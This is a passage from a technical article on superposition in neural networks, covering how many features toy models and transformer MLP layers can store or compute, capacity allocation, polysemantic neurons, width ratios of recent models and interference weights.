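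If too many features can be present at once, no method can recover their strengths from h. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours, storing red, green and blue in directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both give h = (1/3, 0), because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out. If at most two colours can be present, each h corresponds to only one set of strengths.

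They then prove when the toy network's own formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), identifies exactly which of m features are present, if each feature is either 0 or 1. When the features' directions are evenly spread in d dimensions with little overlap and features occur at random, the formula succeeds with high probability if the expected number present is well below d/log m. If it must succeed for every possible combination, the limit is only about √d, because the overlaps with k present features might all have the same sign and add up to k/√d. For example, 50 directions in 25 dimensions can be arranged so that every pair overlaps by 1/7. The formula is then guaranteed to work for any three features, and they show that it also works for one combination of six.

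Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few linear measurements. If at most k of m numbers are nonzero, then in various settings recovery from d measurements requires d to be at least a constant times

k · log(m/k)

For a fixed k, m can grow exponentially with d. But as Elhage and colleagues point out, in their model each feature is present with a fixed probability p, so k is about pm and grows with the number of features. The condition then becomes

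m ≤ constant · d / (p · log(1/p))

so the number of features can grow only in proportion to d. Apart from the constant, the formula allows about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001. The methods used in compressed sensing are more powerful than one matrix and a ReLU, so this is an upper limit on what the toy network can store. In a language model the outcome depends on what the additional features are like. If they are ever rarer, k grows slowly and there is room for a great many of them.

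### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a budget that training divides among the features. The capacity of feature i is

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each of three features 120 degrees apart has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities can never add up to more than d.

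If more capacity for a feature never increases the loss, then in the best allocation, all features with a capacity between 0 and 1 would reduce the loss at the same rate, λ, if given slightly more. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of them to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss at a rate below λ, and it gets a full dimension if the last small amount still reduces the loss at a rate above λ. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each further bit of capacity reduces the loss less than the one before. If returns increase instead, the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or no capacity.

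To get explicit formulas, Scherlis and colleagues studied a layer whose d neurons each square a weighted sum of the features, and whose target output is Σ I_i x_i². This layer computes something, unlike the storage network. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. They also have the same kurtosis κ, which is the average of x⁴ and is larger for rarer features. The loss is

(κ − 1) Σ (|w_i|² − I_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

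The first sum is the error in representing the features and the second is the interference. As features become rarer, κ grows and interference matters less by comparison. Minimizing the loss shows that features share dimensions only if κ is greater than 3, and that a feature shares if its importance lies between

2λ/(κ − 1) and λ

Features above this range get their own dimension, and the network drops those below it. If a feature is present with probability p and, when present, is uniformly distributed over an interval centred on zero, κ is 9/(5p), so sharing starts when p falls below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 from the two-feature calculation, though the tasks differ. At p = 0.01, κ is 180, and among the features that share dimensions, the most important can be about 90 times as important as the least important.

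These formulas also suggest that adding dimensions would increase the total budget and so lower λ, which would move both ends of the range down. Some features that shared dimensions would then get their own, and some that the network dropped would start sharing. The number of shared features could fall or rise, depending on how many features have low importance.

A feature's capacity doesn't determine how many other features it overlaps with. Scherlis and colleagues proved that if the capacities add up to exactly d, the features fall into separate blocks and overlap only within their own block. The storage networks tended to form many small blocks, such as opposite pairs and triangles. In the quadratic network, all the features that shared dimensions were in one large block. With small blocks, one can choose axes that each mix only a few features, but with a large block the axes have to mix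 many. The number of features a polysemantic neuron responds to may therefore depend on the architecture as well as on how many features the network stores.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, recover the block structure from the eigenvalues of W Wᵀ. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on a line perpendicular to it. The eigenvalues are 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the line. Their inverses, 2/3 and 1/2, are the features' capacities.

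### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

This doesn't yet explain polysemantic neurons. The storage network's h, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis, so calling one of its coordinates polysemantic wouldn't mean much.

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, so that h = ReLU(W x). This makes the layer's coordinates neurons, which form a privileged basis. If the layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

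In one experiment, networks with five neurons were trained on ten features, each three-quarters as important as the one before. For each level of feature rarity, 1,000 networks were trained and the best was kept. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When features were present 20 to 50 percent of the time, the three most important still had their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. At 5 to 8 percent, eight features shared the five neurons, and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4 percent or less, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

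Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this experiment. Copying the input doesn't require a nonlinearity in the middle, so if the neurons have biases, training makes the biases positive and the neurons behave linearly. But networks trained to output the absolute value of each feature, which do need the nonlinearity, showed the same shift towards polysemantic neurons as features became rarer. In both experiments the neurons receive the features directly, while the neurons in a transformer's MLP layer receive them from a residual stream that has fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons.

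### Predictions about real neurons

Elhage and colleagues think the best evidence for their toy models is that the models agree with what was already known about real networks. The theory correctly predicts that polysemantic neurons exist and that one layer can contain both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons. It also predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth, and the researchers attribute this to later layers detecting rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. In transformers, they had found that neurons in the first MLP layer are especially polysemantic. They suggest that this layer may determine which meaning a token has, such as whether "die" is an English or a German word, and such features would be very rare.

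The explanations based on rarity are weak evidence for the theory. They account for polysemantic neurons in late layers of a vision model and in the first layer of a language model, but neither explanation is based on a measurement of how rare the features are. The theory could have explained the opposite pattern just as easily. Elhage and colleagues list estimating the rarity and importance of features in real models as an open problem.

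In the networks that compute absolute values, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. The strongest activations of such a neuron should nearly all come from its main feature, while weaker ones should have mixed causes. Similarly, different concepts in language models tend to activate the same neuron at different levels.

The toy models also suggest that features should often share neurons if they rarely occur together. If so, different training runs should produce some of the same mixtures. But the few neurons that recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds usually have clear interpretations. This gives the prediction little support, though it doesn't refute it, since there may be many equally good ways to group rare features.

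### What the toy model leaves out

Elhage and colleagues generated their own data, so they knew which features their networks had to store and could tell a neuron with two meanings from one whose single meaning they had failed to recognize. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model. The reconstruction loss is also artificial, since a language model is trained to predict the next token and has to keep only the information that helps with that. Equally large errors in two features can have very different effects on the prediction, and importance weights capture this only crudely because they are the same for every input.

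The amount of data matters too. Sun and colleagues trained the storage network on fixed datasets, with 1,000 features and two dimensions. As the datasets grew, the test error rose to a peak at 500 examples and then fell.

The most serious simplification is treating the features as independent. Elhage and colleagues ran some experiments with features that weren't. Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there wasn't enough room, and sometimes the network stored only their combination. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

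Interference between features that occur together can even be useful. Suppose two features always occur together at the same strength s, and the network stores both in one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. Each output is then s/2 from the feature itself plus s/2 from the other feature's interference, which adds up to the correct value, s. This works even if both features are present in every input, so rarity isn't the only reason for features to share directions.

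Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found signs of this in real text when they used the same kind of network to store which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words, such as sports terms or names, formed clusters. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This fits their mathematical argument that the squared weights add up to about m if the network gives every feature a direction of length 1 and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, but only to d if it stores just the d main patterns in which words occur together. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, and the words for seasons and holidays lay near the months they occur with.

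The clusters were visible in two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, but the circle of months matches correlations that Prieto and colleagues measured directly in the text. It is debatable whether using such patterns counts as representing more features than dimensions. There are more words than dimensions, but if d patterns could predict every word exactly, only d quantities would vary independently.

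For polysemantic neurons, it matters whether the features that share a direction are related. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish structural interference, which occurs among related features such as the days of the week, from incidental interference. In the incidental case, features such as marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions because they hardly ever occur together. A neuron would seem polysemantic if it responded to both of those subjects, but would seem to have one meaning if it responded to both "December" and "Christmas".

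The number of dimensions can determine which kind of sharing occurs. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle, with related features side by side. With six to ten, the features formed opposite pairs and the network relied on the ReLU to remove the interference. The overlap disappeared only with twelve dimensions, one for each feature.

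## What expanding the residual stream into more neurons does

An MLP layer expands the d numbers of the residual stream into n neurons, then compresses the result back to d numbers. The toy networks that only store features have no such wider hidden layer. In a transformer, the expansion can undo some of the overlap between features, but only with the nonlinearity, and the overlap returns when the layer writes its output to the residual stream.

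### Width ratios in real models

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an MLP layer typically has four neurons per residual dimension, and most models since then have stayed close to that ratio. The dimensions below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for the Llama models, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) for Qwen3-8B, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) for the DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models replace each MLP layer with hundreds of small ones, called experts, and use only seven of them for each token, so the table lists both the number of neurons used for each token and the total.

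| Model | Layers | d | n per layer | n/d | n/d over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 4 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 3.5 | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 3.25 | 410 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 3 | 108 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in use per token | 43 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 3.5 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all experts | 43 | 4,096 | 526,336 | 128.5 | 5,526 |
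| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in use per token | 61 | 7,168 | 21,504 | 3 | 183 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all experts | 61 | 7,168 | 1,182,720 | 165 | 10,065 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.1 8B have the same residual dimension d and use the same number of neurons per token in each layer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 37 times as many to select from. Other recent mixture-of-experts models also use a small fraction of their neurons for each token. Per residual dimension, the model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) uses 2.8 of its 40 neurons, and the one in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses 3.2 of 173.

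Layers can be much wider even without experts. *GSPMD* (2021), which presents software for dividing a model among many processors, describes test models with d = 8,192 and n = 65,536, a ratio of 8. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018), about an earlier system of this kind, reports training transformers with up to 262,144 neurons per layer. Its designers increased the number of neurons in proportion to the number of processors to keep the memory needed on each processor constant.

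The ratio of neurons to the residual stream's width, d, can be misleading when comparing gated and ungated layers, because each gated neuron has a second reading vector and therefore more weights. Llama's gated layers, with a ratio of 3.5, have 10.5d² weights, while GPT-2's ungated layers, with a ratio of 4, have 8d².

Every layer writes to the same residual stream. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a transformer with 50 layers, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through, the earlier layers together contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and these neurons have to communicate through it with an equal number in the later layers. Attention heads use the same dimensions too. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues also expect stronger pressure towards superposition in the residual stream than among neurons, since the stream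 has no privileged basis.

The DeepSeek-V4 models loosen this limit somewhat. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as having four parallel residual streams, each with 4,096 dimensions. Over all its layers, the model has about 151 neurons in use per residual dimension if we count one stream, and about 38 if we count all four.

### Why the matrix alone separates nothing

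W_in turns d numbers into n numbers, but when n is larger than d, the n results can't all vary independently. In GPT-2 small, W_in · x stays in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions, so its 3,072 dot products always satisfy at least 2,304 independent linear equations. If three neurons have input weights that are unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, the only such equation is that their dot products add up to zero.

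This limits what anyone can learn from the expanded vector before the nonlinearity acts. Take a weighted sum of the n dot products, with the weights in a vector u. Then

u · (W_in · x) = (W_inᵀ · u) · x

The right-hand side is the dot product of x with a direction in the residual stream, so a linear readout of the stream could compute the same quantity without the expansion. Two features that interfere in every linear readout of the stream therefore also interfere in every linear readout of the expanded vector. Without f, the whole layer would be equivalent to a single d × d matrix, W_out · W_in, apart from constants added by the biases.

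An attention layer can contain an expansion of this kind. *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021) discusses T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters and a residual stream of about 1,000 dimensions. Each of its attention layers has 128 heads of 128 dimensions, about 16,000 in total, and compresses their output back to the width of the stream. A nonlinear function determines which tokens each head takes information from, but the head transforms the information itself only with matrices. The paper's theory predicts that adding parameters to this internal expansion helps less than widening the residual stream, and in its experiments many of T5's parameters were redundant. The result doesn't apply to MLP layers, which have a nonlinearity in the middle of the expansion.

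ReLU breaks the linear equations by setting negative numbers to zero. In the earlier example with three features 120 degrees apart, each feature activates only its own neuron, so the activation vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These span three dimensions, although the inputs lay in a plane. A later matrix can read each feature without interference from the other two, which was impossible before the ReLU.

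ReLU adds no information, though. If two combinations of features produce the same residual stream vector, they also produce the same activations, however many neurons the layer has.

### Five features in a plane

A slightly larger example shows both what the nonlinearity can do and where it fails. Let d = 2, and let five features have directions v_1 to v_5 at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, like the corners of a pentagon. The storage networks arrived at this arrangement when features were rare. Give each feature its own ReLU neuron, which reads along the feature's direction with a bias of −0.309:

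a_i = ReLU(v_i · x − 0.309)

The bias matches the overlap between neighbours, which is cos 72° = 0.309. If only the feature at 0 degrees is present, at strength 1, its own neuron receives 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The two neighbouring neurons receive 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two receive −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, which ReLU turns into zero. Here are the five activations for this case and some others, where each feature present has strength 1.

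| Features present | Neuron at 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 72° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0°, 72° and 144° | 0.191 | 1.309 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer works when one feature or two neighbouring features are present, but it fails when the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both present. Each of their neurons receives 1 from its own feature and −0.809 from the other. The sum, 0.191, is below the threshold, so neither neuron fires. The neuron at 72 degrees receives 0.309 from each of the two features, or 0.618, and fires even though its own feature is absent.

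More neurons wouldn't help. The sum of the two directions is 0.618 times the direction at 72 degrees, so the residual stream is the same as if the feature at 72 degrees were present alone at strength 0.618. If all five features are present, they cancel out, and the stream is the same as if none were.

The right neurons fire for 16 of the 32 possible combinations of features, so the layer's error rate depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, the layer is wrong on half of all inputs. If each is present 10 percent of the time, it is wrong on about 4 percent. At 1 percent, it is wrong on 0.05 percent of all inputs, or roughly 1 percent of those that contain any feature. Extra neurons can therefore separate features in superposition only while few of those features are active. With more dimensions, the layer can tolerate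 more active features, because the interference from k active features in d dimensions typically grows like √(k/d).

The bias that keeps these neurons monosemantic also prevents a feature weaker than 0.309 from activating its own neuron. If strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the layer misses 31 percent of the occurrences. Without the bias, each neuron would be polysemantic, responding fully to its own feature and 0.309 times as strongly to the two neighbouring ones. Separating the features doesn't require monosemantic neurons, though, because if only one feature is present at a time, suitable weighted sums of the five activations recover its strength exactly, however weak it is.

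### The way back to the residual stream

Each neuron adds a multiple of its column c_i of W_out to the stream, and when n is larger than d, the columns can't all be perpendicular. In the five-feature example, the five outputs lie in a plane, where at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other.

Suppose each neuron writes along the direction it reads, which strengthens the feature it detects. With only the feature at 0 degrees present, the layer adds 0.691 times that feature's direction, and the stream now contains the feature at strength 1.691. In a second layer with the same weights, the neuron at 72 degrees would receive 1.691 × 0.309 = 0.523, which exceeds its threshold by 0.214, so it would fire even though its feature is absent. This happens even though every neuron in the first layer was monosemantic and only the correct one fired. A more negative bias would prevent the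 error, but the second layer would then miss more weak features.

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. The Welch bound implies that if the 3,072 writing directions of one layer each have length 1, the largest overlap between any two is at least 0.031 in size. For the 36,864 neurons of all twelve layers, this minimum is 0.036, so having twelve times as many directions hardly raises it. Interference depends more on how many neurons are active at once. If 100 neurons with random writing directions each add a vector of length 1, a later neuron that reads along some other direction typically receives about √(100/768), or 0.36, in interference. A wider layer can keep this interference low if few of its neurons are active at a time, but interference grows if the added width means that more neurons are active.

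How much a neuron's writing direction overlaps with its own reading direction also matters. When neuron i fires, it changes the stream's dot product with its own reading vector by

a_i (r_i · c_i)

The neuron strengthens what it detects if this number is positive, as in the pentagon, and weakens it if the number is negative. For example, a ReLU neuron with no bias, a reading vector of length 1 and c_i = −r_i removes any positive component along its reading direction.

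Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that some MLP neurons have very negative cosine similarity between their input and output weights. They suggest that these neurons clear space in the residual stream, where information otherwise stays until a later layer removes it. The negative similarity is unlikely to be due to chance, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But the weights don't show when a neuron fires, and Elhage and colleagues note that such neurons may delete information only under certain conditions. The token detectors in OPT that remove the current token would be an example.

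A model's architecture can prevent some of the overlap between neurons' outputs. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) describes a model with one expert per residual coordinate. Each expert can read the whole stream but writes only to its own coordinate, so the outputs of different experts are perpendicular, though neurons within an expert still write along the same line. In one test with d = 448, each expert had 48 neurons, so the layer had 48 neurons per residual dimension. After about a billion tokens of training, an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation had a loss 0.13 nats lower (nats are the units of loss with natural logarithms), with less than a fifth as many parameters. The models also differ in how they select neurons, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from separating the outputs.

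### Interference weights

The connection from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in a later layer is a virtual weight, a term that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021. Leaving aside normalization and everything in between, the virtual weight from neuron i to neuron j is the dot product r_j · c_i, where r_j is the reading vector of the later neuron. Between two layers with n neurons each, there are n² virtual weights, but training can't choose them one by one. They form a matrix of rank at most d, and d(2n − d) independent numbers are enough to specify such a matrix. With a width ratio of r = n/d, the number of free choices per virtual weight is

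d(2n − d) / n² = 2/r − 1/r²

Wider layers have more possible connections, but training can set a smaller share of them freely. That share is 0.44 for an expansion ratio of 4 and 0.23 for a ratio of 8. The remaining connections follow from those, and some of them may serve no purpose.

The same problem affects connections between features, even if researchers have identified the features correctly. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrates this with the storage network. Ideally, that network would connect each feature's input only to its own output, so the matrix WᵀW would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the pentagon, the values off the diagonal are 0.309 and −0.809 instead. The paper calls these unwanted connections between different features interference weights.

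Olah and colleagues' main network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it twice from different random seeds, and the useful weights agreed between runs while the interference weights were unrelated. This might offer a way to tell the two kinds apart. Discarding the small weights would not reliably remove the interference, though, because in networks trained on a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size. The researchers describe all these results as very preliminary.

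In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson then looked for these weights in a trained transformer. The model has a single layer with d = 256 and n = 1,024, so its width ratio is 4. It has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalization or biases. To avoid working with polysemantic neurons, they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features. A transcoder is a wide layer with few active units that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. They then calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights that connect tokens, positions, features and outputs, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

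Each weight was scored on its effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss on average. An interference weight is one that is irrelevant or harmful.

The clearest example involves the token "IN". The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which "IN" comes before the final "E". But on the direct path from the current token to the output, which bypasses attention and the MLP layer, the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

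A formula that Turner and colleagues derive makes it easier to see how such a weight can survive training. Suppose a virtual weight w adds w to the score of token j, and the model gives j a probability of p_j. If j is not the correct next token, removing the weight changes the loss by

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−w)))

For a positive w, this is always negative, so a weight towards a token that never comes next can only do harm. But the harm is tiny if other parts of the model already make the token improbable. With w = 5 and p_j = 0.001, for instance, removing the weight would lower the loss by only about 0.001 nats each time "IN" appears. There is then little training pressure to remove it, particularly if doing so would disturb useful weights that depend on the same directions. In the actual model, the "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

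Ineffective weights were very common. Removing the least effective 70 percent of all virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's loss was 3.38, while guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 8.32. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the effectiveness range, but only helpful ones remained at the top.

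Turner and colleagues also measured how 7,765 randomly chosen weights affected the loss. On average, 47.6 percent of them lowered it, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In total, the helpful weights lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. Keeping only 2.4 percent of the weights would preserve an estimated 90 percent of the benefit. That would still leave about eight million weights to interpret in a very small model, and the estimate ignores how removing one weight changes the effect of another.

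The "utions" example is strong evidence because tokens and outputs have obvious meanings, so it doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features. Turner and colleagues concede that several of the transcoder's features were polysemantic. The example also shows that compressing 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions can cause interference without any neurons. But they studied only one model, with one width ratio, and the model's loss was still falling when training ended. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a wider MLP layer would have more or less interference.

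### Neurons per dimension and features per neuron

The width ratio says nothing by itself about how many features each neuron would have to represent. The three counts are related by

m/d = (m/n) · (n/d)

Designers choose n/d, but the other two ratios depend on m. In GPT-2 small, n/d is 4. If one of its MLP layers handled 1,536 features, the residual stream would have two features per dimension and would have to hold them in superposition, but the layer would have two neurons per feature. If the layer handled 100,000 features, each neuron would have to represent about 33 of them on average, or more if each feature used several neurons.

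Available estimates of m don't settle which case is closer to the truth. In 2025, Olah and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was training transcoders with tens of millions of features to describe its models, and they worried that billions might eventually be necessary. Llama 3.1 8B has only about 459,000 MLP neurons in total, far too few for each of those features to have its own. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 72 million, counting every expert, which would be enough for tens of millions of features but not for billions. These comparisons are rough, because the features came from other models and researchers choose how many features a transcoder has.

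Adding neurons while d stays fixed reduces the number of features per neuron only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The storage networks often used extra dimensions to represent features they had previously dropped. A transformer could likewise use extra neurons to compute features that narrower MLP layers had no capacity to compute.

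## How many features a layer of a given width can compute

A layer with n neurons can compute more than n features if the features share neurons, much as the storage networks fitted in extra features by sharing directions. Computing features is harder than storing them, though, because each neuron applies its nonlinearity to a mixture of features, and later layers must still recover the correct values from the result.

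### A network that computes absolute values

In the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, and the network computes

h = ReLU(W_1 x)

y = ReLU(W_2 h + b)

Computing the absolute value of one feature takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this arrangement.

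They then gave networks 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no two share a neuron. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the 21st was about 1 percent as important as the first. When each feature was present 30 percent of the time or always, every neuron served a single feature. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3 percent, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled features of low importance, while the other neurons still served one feature each. At 0.1 percent, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

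In a network with only a little sharing, Elhage and colleagues traced how one neuron can serve two features. The neuron reads the first feature strongly and the second weakly, and its output weights make up for the difference. With the weights they give as an example,

h = ReLU(2x_1 − ½x_2)

and the neuron adds ½h to the first output and 2h to the second. If only the second feature is present, at −1, then h is ½. The second output receives 1, which is correct, and the first receives an error of only ¼. If only the first feature is present, at 1, then h is 2. The first output receives 1, which is correct, but the second receives 4 when it should be 0.

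Another neuron removes this large error by lowering the second output whenever the first feature is positive. If it subtracts 5x_1, the second output receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. When both features are present, the second output can be too low, as in the storage networks. But this network also uses part of a neuron to make harmful positive interference negative.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

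An absolute value depends on one input, but many features of text depend on a combination of inputs. Detecting the German article "die", for example, requires both the token "die" and a German context. The simplest model of such a feature is a logical AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. One ReLU neuron can compute it as ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

With m input features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs this way would take 499,500 neurons. In 2024, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni posed the problem of doing it with fewer neurons when few inputs are present at once. The following construction is from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024).

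Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs. Each weight is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and every bias is −1. A neuron's activation is therefore one less than the number of its inputs that are present, or 0 if none are. The average activation of the neurons connected to both input i and input j indicates whether both inputs are present. If they are, each of these neurons has an activation of at least 1. If only i is present, a neuron in this group fires only if it is also connected to another input that is present. Most aren't, so the average stays low.

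As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, consider an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, 1,000 inputs and p = 0.1. About 31 neurons (3,072 × 0.1²) read any given pair of inputs. When three inputs are present, the average output of those neurons is about 1.1 for a pair that is present, 0.2 for a pair with one member present and 0.03 for a pair with neither. If an average above 3/4 counts as a yes, a layer with random weights of this kind gets all 499,500 answers right for more than 99 percent of the possible sets of three inputs. Each neuron reads about 100 inputs and contributes to about 5,000 ANDs, so it would look highly polysemantic on inspection.

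The method fails when too many inputs are present. With ten present, the average for a pair missing one member rises to about 0.9, and the layer would produce many false positives. A smaller p would reduce this interference, but fewer neurons would read each pair, making the averages less reliable.

Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs present at once, the error in every AND can be kept below ε with a number of neurons proportional to

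(log m)⁸ / ε²

This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the theorem guarantees nothing for layers of practical size.

### Reading the inputs from a residual stream

So far each input has had its own coordinate, but a neuron in a transformer reads its inputs from a residual stream where their directions overlap. Hänni and colleagues therefore set each neuron's weights to the sum of its inputs' directions. The dot product of these weights with the residual stream approximates the number of those inputs that are present.

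The approximation would be poor in the example above. A neuron that reads 100 inputs picks up 100 small overlaps from each feature present. With random directions in 768 dimensions and three features present, these add up to an error of about √(300/768), or 0.63, in a quantity where 1 must be distinguished from 2. Averaging over 31 neurons reduces the random part of the error, but ReLU removes only negative values, so some error remains as a positive bias.

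Hänni and colleagues prove that the construction can still work with overlapping inputs if both the number of neurons and the dimension of the input grow like √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of neurons therefore rises from a power of log m to roughly √m. This is still far fewer than one neuron per AND, since the number of ANDs grows like m².

### A limit from counting weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a limit that holds for any arrangement of neurons when the weights must determine which ANDs the network computes and where each one appears in the output.

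The simplest version of their argument needs only counting. Fix q different pairs of inputs and consider every order in which their ANDs could appear. There are q! orders, and each requires a different setting of the weights. If B bits describe the weights, there are at most 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂(q!), or roughly

q · log₂(q/e)

where e is about 2.718. They prove that B must still grow like q log q if the network makes mistakes, provided that it is right on a fixed share, greater than half, of the inputs that contain exactly one of the q pairs and nothing else. The proof makes no assumption about the activation function or the wiring.

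To turn bits into neurons, Adler and Shavit assume a constant number of layers, each an n × n matrix, and a constant number of bits per weight. The number of neurons must then satisfy

n ≥ constant · √(q log q)

which means that q can be at most proportional to n²/log n. By comparison, n dimensions can store exponentially many features if few are present at once. Computing features therefore uses up a layer's capacity much faster than storing them.

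They also construct networks that come close to this limit. If at most two inputs are present at a time, a number of neurons proportional to √q · log q is enough to compute any q ANDs. Both inputs and outputs are in superposition, the network has a constant number of layers, and a threshold on its outputs gives the exact answers. The formula leaves out a constant factor. With a factor of 1 and a base-2 logarithm, 3,072 neurons would be enough for about 40,000 ANDs, or 13 per neuron.

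Adler and Shavit assign neurons differently from Hänni and colleagues, who give each input a random set of neurons, with enough overlap between two inputs' sets to compute their AND. Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own random set of neurons and route both of its inputs to that set. This works well if each input contributes to few outputs. An input that contributed to thousands would partly activate thousands of sets and cause interference everywhere. Their network therefore handles inputs that contribute to more than q^(1/4) outputs differently. When q is 10,000, this threshold is 10 outputs.

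### What the limit means for a wider layer

This limit grows as n² only if the vector the neurons read has as many entries as there are neurons. Widening only a transformer's MLP layer increases n but leaves the length of that vector, d, unchanged. An ungated layer has 2dn weights, so its capacity to store choices then grows in proportion to n rather than n².

The table applies the simple counting argument to a single layer, assuming 16 bits per weight and no errors. The first row has the dimensions of GPT-2 small.

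| d | n | Weights | Features with one neuron each | Limit on ANDs with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 3,072 | 4.7 million | 3,072 | 3.7 million |
| 768 | 6,144 | 9.4 million | 6,144 | 7.1 million |
| 1,536 | 6,144 | 18.9 million | 6,144 | 13.6 million |

Doubling n alone doubles the number of dedicated neurons and nearly doubles the limit with sharing. Doubling d as well nearly quadruples that limit. A wider layer could either give more features their own neurons or compute more features by sharing, and the limit doesn't determine which. Nobody has shown that a single layer can come close to these limits, and trained networks probably don't use all 16 bits of each weight so efficiently.

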